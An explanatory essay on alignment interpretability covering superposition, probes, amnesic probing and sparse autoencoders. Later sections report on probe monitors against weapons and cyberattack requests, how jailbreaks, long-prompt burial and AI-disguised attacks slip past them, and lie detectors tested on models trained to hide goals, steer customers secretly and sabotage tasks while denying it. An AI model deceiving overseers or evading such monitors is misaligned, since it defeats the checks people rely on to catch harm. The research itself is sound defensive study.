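# Should Alignment Researchers Impose Internal Structure on Models or Discover What Emerges?

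## The two routes and the ideas needed to compare them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, relies on it because developers choose a neural network's architecture, data and training objective but don't write the internal machinery that training produces. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Researchers can either constrain a network before training so that it develops parts people recognise, or train it in the ordinary way and look for structure afterwards.

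Amodei gives several reasons for looking inside models. A model might learn to deceive people or seek power, and questioning it would not settle whether it had, since a deceptive model could lie in its answers. A model may also contain knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers filter its answers, but users find ways around the filters ("jailbreaks"), and the only way to discover a new jailbreak is to stumble on it. Someone who could read the model's internals might detect the deception directly, or find the dangerous knowledge and remove it.

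### Activations, features and concepts

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for one input are its activations. A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations, which one can treat as a vector, a single point in a 4,000-dimensional space called the layer's latent space.

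Its axes come without labels, but some directions in it appear to mean something. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to a well-known result on word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for individual words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". One direction seems to carry gender and another royalty. From findings like this comes the working hypothesis that a network represents each feature as a direction, and that an activation vector h is a weighted sum of such directions:

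h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The hypothesis makes some engineering sense because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

A feature is a property that the network represents. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "red" or "legal text". The two need not match. Elhage and colleagues considered but rejected defining features as properties that humans understand, because AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They preferred to define a feature, loosely, as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. Much of the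 disagreement over the two routes is about how far a model's features and people's concepts overlap.

### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers have found neurons in image models that respond to a single feature, such as curves or car wheels. Such neurons are rare in language models. Most neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

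*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to draw. A layer with two neurons, whose latent space is a plane, has to store three features: French text, a mention of a dog, and legal text. Three arrows of equal length, starting at the plane's origin and spaced 120 degrees apart, represent the features. The reading for each feature is how far the activation vector extends along that feature's arrow. When only the dog feature is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −½ along each of the other two. A ReLU, the common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false readings, so all three features are recovered exactly.

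Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If two are present at strength 1, they are each read back at half strength. If all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish the input from one with no features. The neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes of the sheet. If the dog arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron rises for dogs and falls for both French and legal text, while the vertical neuron rises for one of those two and falls for the other. The features are arranged in an orderly way, but someone inspecting the neurons one at a time would see no clear pattern.

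Rarity makes the trade-off worthwhile. If each feature turns up independently on one input in a hundred, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any of the three contain only one. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

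The mathematics behind this is a contest between two terms. For a purely linear network the training loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second, the interference, rises as their directions overlap, and in a linear network it always makes an extra feature beyond the number of dimensions a bad deal. A ReLU changes the sums. When only one feature is present, negative overlaps like the −½ above cost nothing, and superposition begins to pay. There is also far more room in large layers than the flat sheet suggests: a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

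Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two neurons store one feature each, and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again. In true superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature.

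If superposition is an efficient way to compress, a network prevented from using it must represent fewer features or be larger. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives this as the pessimistic view of imposed structure. Researchers who interpret a model after training instead have to untangle a very large number of overlapping directions. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may have a billion.

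### Before training or after it

Imposed structure is organisation that researchers fix in advance through the architecture, the loss function or the labels. These methods differ in how strictly they enforce that structure. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes constraints in the loss from constraints in the architecture. A penalty in the loss works with any network, but it only encourages the desired structure, and if breaking the rule improves task performance enough, the trained network will break it. A constraint built into the architecture holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, but the network cannot break the rule even where doing so would help.

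Researchers apply post-hoc methods to a finished model, without changing how it was trained. They can use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They can also intervene on the model by ablation (removing part of the network to see what changes) or by steering (adding or removing a direction in the activations).

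The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a sharper test for sorting methods than timing alone. It calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing those parts directly changes what the model does. A probe for legal text fails this test because it isn't part of that path, so deleting it leaves the model's answers unchanged. A concept bottleneck model passes because it has to compute its answer from a set of named variables, so editing the "legal text" variable can change the answer.

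The test is good, but two cases are hard to classify. The first is a direction that a researcher finds after training. It may well lie on the path even though the tool that found it does not, and steering depends on this. But the researcher has to show it by experiment for each direction, whereas a bottleneck puts its variables on the path by construction. The second is a hybrid with a side channel, a set of unnamed variables that also feed the output and so preserve performance. Gao and colleagues count these hybrids as intrinsic, at some loss of fidelity. But a wide enough side channel could leave the named variables on the path with almost no effect on the output.

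### Rudin against explaining black boxes

The best-known general argument for imposing structure comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). She takes an "explanation" to be a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first model's behaviour. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

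Even agreement on every output would not be enough. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that does not use race can still produce scores that race helps to predict. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS is such a model. As an alternative, she offers a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. A learning algorithm produced the list, and it predicts about as well as COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs.

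The argument is strongest against stand-in models, but most tools that alignment researchers use are not stand-ins. A claim such as "removing this direction stops the model from recognising legal text" does not copy the model, and it can be simply true. The worry about the missing 10% remains, because a model that rarely deceives could do so in the part of its behaviour that the explanation gets wrong.

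Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, but her best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, like age or number of arrests. A language model starts from raw text, so someone must first define the meaningful features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends her argument to language models. It is by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, which builds language models with named concepts inside. They point out that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing in it pushes representations to divide into meaningful units. Post-hoc tools may still succeed, but they aren't guaranteed to.

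In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their cautionary example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words more heavily than others. Some researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of the model's decisions, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

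### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) makes the opposing argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on the history of AI. He observes that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, gained from it in the short run, and then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", and that designers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover structure for itself.

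A list of concepts that people choose before training seems to be what he warns against. If he is right, a model that must reason through such a list will fall further behind unconstrained models as computing power grows, and developers will drop it. The objection does not apply to post-hoc methods, because they do not change training.

Sutton was writing about performance, though, and a chess program's only purpose was to win. An alignment researcher might accept a somewhat weaker model to be able to read it. Sutton's account of computer vision also leaves room for some imposed structure, since he notes that modern networks still build in convolution (applying the same small filter all over an image) and certain invariances. The company Goodfire similarly considers its "intentional design" programme consistent with the lesson, because it wants to guide training by watching what a model learns,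 without hard-wiring human preconceptions. The lesson also doesn't imply that anyone will manage to read what unconstrained training produces. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, which suggests that cataloguing them would be very difficult.

The main question is whether the performance handicap from imposed structure grows with compute. Madsen and colleagues report that their concept constraints caused a small, fixed handicap across three orders of magnitude of compute. If that pattern holds at the largest scales, the Bitter Lesson loses most of its force as an argument against this kind of structure.

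### Cost, scale and faithfulness

Comparing methods this different requires common measures, and three recur throughout the literature. The first, competitiveness cost, is the capability lost or the extra compute needed because of a method. A fair comparison uses models with the same training budget and shows how the gap changes with model size. Post-hoc tools don't reduce the model's capability as long as they only observe, though running them takes compute, and using them to steer the model can damage other abilities.

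A method's scalability is the size of model and range of concepts it can handle before it stops working or requires too many resources. Gao and colleagues found that researchers had tested most intrinsically interpretable designs only at small or moderate scale.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. To show that an explanation can be useful and convincing without being faithful, they imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each decision. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even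 though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. They also want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

A better test is an intervention, in which one uses the explanation to predict the effect of changing part of the model, makes the change, and compares the result with the prediction. Shi and colleagues grade the evidence on a six-level scale. At the bottom, a decoder can extract information about a feature from the activations, which is all that a successful probe shows. Near the top, removing or amplifying the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the explanation correctly predicts the results of changes that nobody used to construct it.

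Interventions can still miss a wrong label. Madsen and colleagues give the case of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation may be right about the computation and perfectly predict the effect of editing the variable, but the name will mislead readers about what the model is using. They therefore separate causal faithfulness, which concerns the variable's role in the output, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its description. Neither can be observed directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to rely on proxy tests with differing assumptions, and that the verdict on an explanation can change with the task and the model.

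## Probes: testing whether a trained model contains a named concept

Probing, the simplest post-hoc method, starts from a concept researchers already have in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability and contrasts it with reverse engineering, in which researchers first split a network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. In probing, people choose the concepts, as they do when they impose structure, but ordinary training has already determined the model's representations.

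### From labelled examples to a tested probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents legal text. She gathers a few thousand passages and labels each one 1 if it is legal text and 0 if it isn't. She runs every passage through the model and saves the activations at one layer, often near the middle. The model computes a separate activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so she either keeps the last token's vector or averages them all. Each passage then has one vector h and one label.

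A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight per activation, c is a constant, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a layer with three neurons, suppose the activations are h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are w = (1.2, −0.4, 2) and c = −1.4. The weighted sum is 3.8, adding c gives 2.4, and p is about 0.92. Training adjusts w and c until p is high on the legal passages and low on the rest, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The trained w is a direction in latent space, and the probe's score depends only on how far an activation vector extends along it.

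To turn the probe's scores into yes-or-no answers, the researcher picks a threshold using passages she kept out of training. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-legal passages that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of legal passages that do. She then measures both rates again on passages she didn't use for training or for picking the threshold. Many papers also report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

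### A concept that is present but unused

A probe can pass this test perfectly even if the model doesn't use the concept it detects. For example, a customer-service model might have a layer of two neurons with activations (a, b), where a is 1 for a complaint and −1 for praise, and b is 1 for a message in French and −1 for one in English. The next layer computes 3a and apologises if the result is positive. A probe can read the message's language perfectly from b, but b doesn't affect whether the model apologises.

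A probe with weights (0, 4) and c = 0 gives every French message a probability of 0.98 and every English one 0.02, so it classifies every message correctly. If we ablate b by setting it to zero, the next layer still computes 3 for complaints and −3 for praise, and every reply stays the same. The model contains the concept "French" but does not use it, at least from this layer onwards.

Badly chosen examples can produce the opposite mistake. If every French message in the probe's training data happens to be a complaint, and every English one praise, then a and b are always equal and the probe will put the same weight on both. Ablating the probe's direction then removes a as well as b. The model stops apologising, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was relying on the language of the message.

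A model can contain a concept without using it, and Madsen and colleagues give this as one reason to build named concepts into a model from the start. The concern is an old one, though, and by 2020 researchers studying grammar in language models had developed several controls for it.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

The earliest of these controls addressed a slightly different problem, which is that a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. The paper then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus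 accuracy on the control.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because this probe could memorise random tags nearly as well as it predicted real ones, its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

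Later work criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task rewards pure memorisation and bears little resemblance to language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity. Researchers still adapt the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to probes that predict whether a model's internal state leads to success on a task. Such a probe could score well just by detecting the state's position and predicting that position's average success rate, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All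 50 of the main probes, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, beat their shuffled controls.

Selectivity would not have exposed the useless probe for French, which is as simple as a probe can be. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied that kind of case. They trained small sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. A probe nevertheless recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word embeddings. When the same kind of model was trained on the full training set, starting from random embeddings instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the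 50% expected from guessing.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, uses a given property. They deleted the property from the model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. To delete it, they trained a linear probe for the property, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Any damage to the activations might hurt BERT, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

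Elazar and colleagues trained a probe on BERT that was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%, a fifth of a point higher than before. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut the accuracy from 94% to 12%, while deleting random information as a control cut it to 56%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no detectable relation to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase-boundary result is limited because BERT may use the information in an earlier layer. When they hid the target word from BERT, as its training does, deleting phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

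The method also removed more information than it appeared to. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran it in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For detailed parts of speech, it removed 765 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions. Removing random directions did more harm than targeted removal, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Two methods that delete more precisely removed just 45 directions each. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65% with one and 71% with the other, but stayed at about 94% when 45 random directions were removed. The results from these more precise methods suggest that BERT does use parts of speech.

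### Monitors for harmful requests

Someone who only wants a monitor can skip most of this. Suppose that in the earlier activation (a, b), b records whether a request is part of a cyberattack, while a alone still determines the reply. The model will help attackers because b doesn't affect its output, but a probe on b will still catch them. An explanation of the model's behaviour based on b would fail, but a monitor is especially useful here because the model doesn't act on b itself. The monitor works as long as b keeps tracking attacks across the requests people actually send, whatever the model does with b.

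Probes suit this job because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations when it writes a reply, so a monitor can reuse them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a text classifier takes about 8 billion.

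False alarms are the harder constraint. If 100 of a million conversations are attacks, a probe that catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 innocent conversations. A developer can't refuse all of these, but can have a better classifier check them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange. Hired attackers made some 198,000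 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single trick that worked on all eight test questions. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps partly because their mistakes are more independent than those of two text classifiers. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a second text classifier's did.

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe problems that arose during development. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that hid an attack in up to a million tokens of ordinary code.

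| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Attacks disguised by an AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
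| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe collapses on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 9,000 to that average, so even a very high score on those tokens disappears. Taking the highest score instead finds every buried attack, but a long innocent prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, any of which could trigger a false alarm. The third classifier, an attention probe, is a compromise that learns how much weight to give each token and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

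Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Passing the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Both still have trouble with attacks that another model has disguised as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop an attacker who adapts. Training does not guarantee that a probe's direction matches whatever makes a request dangerous, so an attacker can look for dangerous requests that the probe misses.

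### Lie detectors

Experts can usually judge from the text whether a request is harmful. Deception is harder to label, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. This also makes probes attractive for detecting deception, since a monitor that reads only the text may be unable to tell a lie from a mistake.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments for answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. They then removed one direction after another, as in amnesic probing, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about whether an argument was deceptive. The direction a probe finds is therefore one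 of many that would work, and it would be a mistake to call it the model's deception direction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

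Cooney and colleagues tested a 2025 lie-detection probe and other detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie about trivia they knew, the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to keep a secret. One of them uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, and writes in its private reasoning that the user is female, but says it has no information about the user's gender. On these models, the 2025 probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from a median of 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A new probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The best detector, at 0.82, was a language model that read the private reasoning, but it had an unfair advantage because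 Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to confirm the lies.

More data and larger probes have since helped a good deal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) assembled 163,016 labelled conversations. To avoid guessing what the model believed, the researchers used only falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation. Many examples add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing exchange, followed by a "Yes" or "No" that is either true or false. The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that were doing office and coding work and had been told to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user didn't ask for, filled in "No" and "Yes" as answers themselves, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

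The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. The gap was much wider when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built from Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

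Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on the secret-keeping models, including seven of the kind that Cooney and colleagues had trained. For five of eight models, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997, compared with 0.75 for the older probes. But reading the activations added little in this test, because asking the model whether it had been truthful and measuring how far it leaned towards "yes" or "no" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91.

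Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe's success with this model was narrow. When the prompt identified a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified a free user, the model gave the same denial, but the probe caught only 2%, so an auditor who tested the model only in that role would have missed the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in its free-tier role the model may not, in any useful sense, believe that it has the goal.

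A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when false alarms must be kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught 57% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 19% at 1%. The experiment replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe may well be a useful monitor, but it can't provide evidence about what went on inside Gemini.

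Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim like "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They judge the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. Better results since then strengthen the case for the weak hope, but the Bird Labs model shows how difficult the strong one would be to achieve.

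### What probing costs and what it leaves out

Like other post-hoc tools that only observe, a probe doesn't make a model less competitive, and its only drawback for users is an occasional mistaken refusal. Probes have also scaled further than most methods, to trillion-parameter models and products in daily use. These advantages hold as long as nobody trains the model against the probe, since that training could hide the signal from it.

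A probe that detects a problem doesn't give developers a way to fix it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) probed seven models for signs that they were about to state something false. Steering the models along the detected direction did not correct the errors in any of them. In models above 410 million parameters, the confidence of the model's own output predicted errors at least as well as the probe did. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could flag an error before the model had written anything.

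The harder part of building a probe is getting labeled examples. They are easy to get for legal text, but to label deception, a researcher must first establish what the model believes, which Cooney and colleagues point out is itself a form of lie detection. The confirmed examples will therefore tend to be lies that some method could already catch. Nobody yet has a collection of lies told by a highly capable model in pursuit of its own aims, the case alignment researchers worry about most.

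A probe also tests only for a concept that someone has thought to look for. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested each secret-keeping model by asking about a specific hidden goal, which they knew because they, or others before them, had put it there. An auditor with no reason to suspect a link to Bird Labs would not have asked about it. With dictionary learning, by contrast, researchers look for directions in the activations before anyone has named them.

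## Dictionary learning: decomposing a trained model's activations into features

A small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, solved it with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect, so nobody would have known to train a probe for it. Dictionary learning suits such cases better than probing because it finds directions first, and people try to interpret them afterward.

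### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

The matrix W and the vector c hold learned weights. The ReLU ensures that no number in z is negative. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

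ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, and b is a constant vector. A dictionary commonly has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the layer has neurons. Researchers often call the directions "features" or "latents", but "entries" is safer because it is disputed whether the directions match the features that the model itself represents.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

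L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the z values to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than neurons could reconstruct every activation perfectly from meaningless directions.

The penalty also makes the readings too small. If a single feature is present at strength 2 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when z is 1.9. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active entries directly. TopK keeps only the k largest values for each input, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

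Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Training a dictionary on a small model takes a moderate amount of compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each dictionary they trained on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

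### Two descriptions of one activation

The layer with two neurons and three features (dog, French text and legal text) shows what the sparsity penalty does. Suppose an SAE has already learned the three unit directions, spaced 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model reads some text and produces the activation (1.5, −0.87). This vector equals 2d₁ + d₃, since 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the second coordinate is −0.87. It also equals 3d₁ + d₂ + 2d₃, since 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and 0.87 − 1.74 = −0.87. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of all three to any description doesn't change the activation.

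The penalty is 3λ for the first description and 6λ for the second, so training favours the first. If d₁ stands for dogs, d₂ for French and d₃ for legal text, the SAE will represent the input as a legal text about dogs that is not in French. This is probably correct if each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, because inputs with only the dog and legal features are then 99 times as common as inputs with all three, but it is probably wrong if most of the model's inputs are French legal texts about dogs.

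Dictionary learning therefore imposes structure too, though on the explanation and not on the model. Researchers assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. Unlike a list of concepts written before training, this assumption leaves open what the features are. If it is wrong, only the explanation suffers. (The literature on disentangled autoencoders contains a general theorem about this kind of ambiguity.)

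Researchers also have to choose the number of active entries, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. Half the samples each contained three of the features, and the other half each contained 20. A TopK dictionary recovered 98.4% of the features when allowed 20 active entries and 23.4% when allowed 50.

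### Scaling up to commercial models

In 2023, researchers trained SAEs on small transformers and found entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among other things. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on a middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed that entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to generate claims that it was the bridge. Other entries responded to deception and to security flaws in code.

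About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features appears to be the size of that dictionary, so the number of active entries was closer to 12 million. The researchers also found entries for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them.

OpenAI trained an SAE with a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4 in the same year. When its researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The SAE evidently failed to capture information in the activations that matters a great deal for prediction.

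Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs and distinguished four claims researchers make about them: that an SAE recovers the structure underlying the activations, that the descriptions of its entries are accurate, that it explains the computation the model performs, and that it is useful for some task. One claim can hold for an SAE when another does not, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between studies.

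### Recovering the model's features

Feature splitting is one sign that an SAE does not simply list the model's features. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics where a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry. Both descriptions may be reasonable, but no dictionary size is obviously the correct one.

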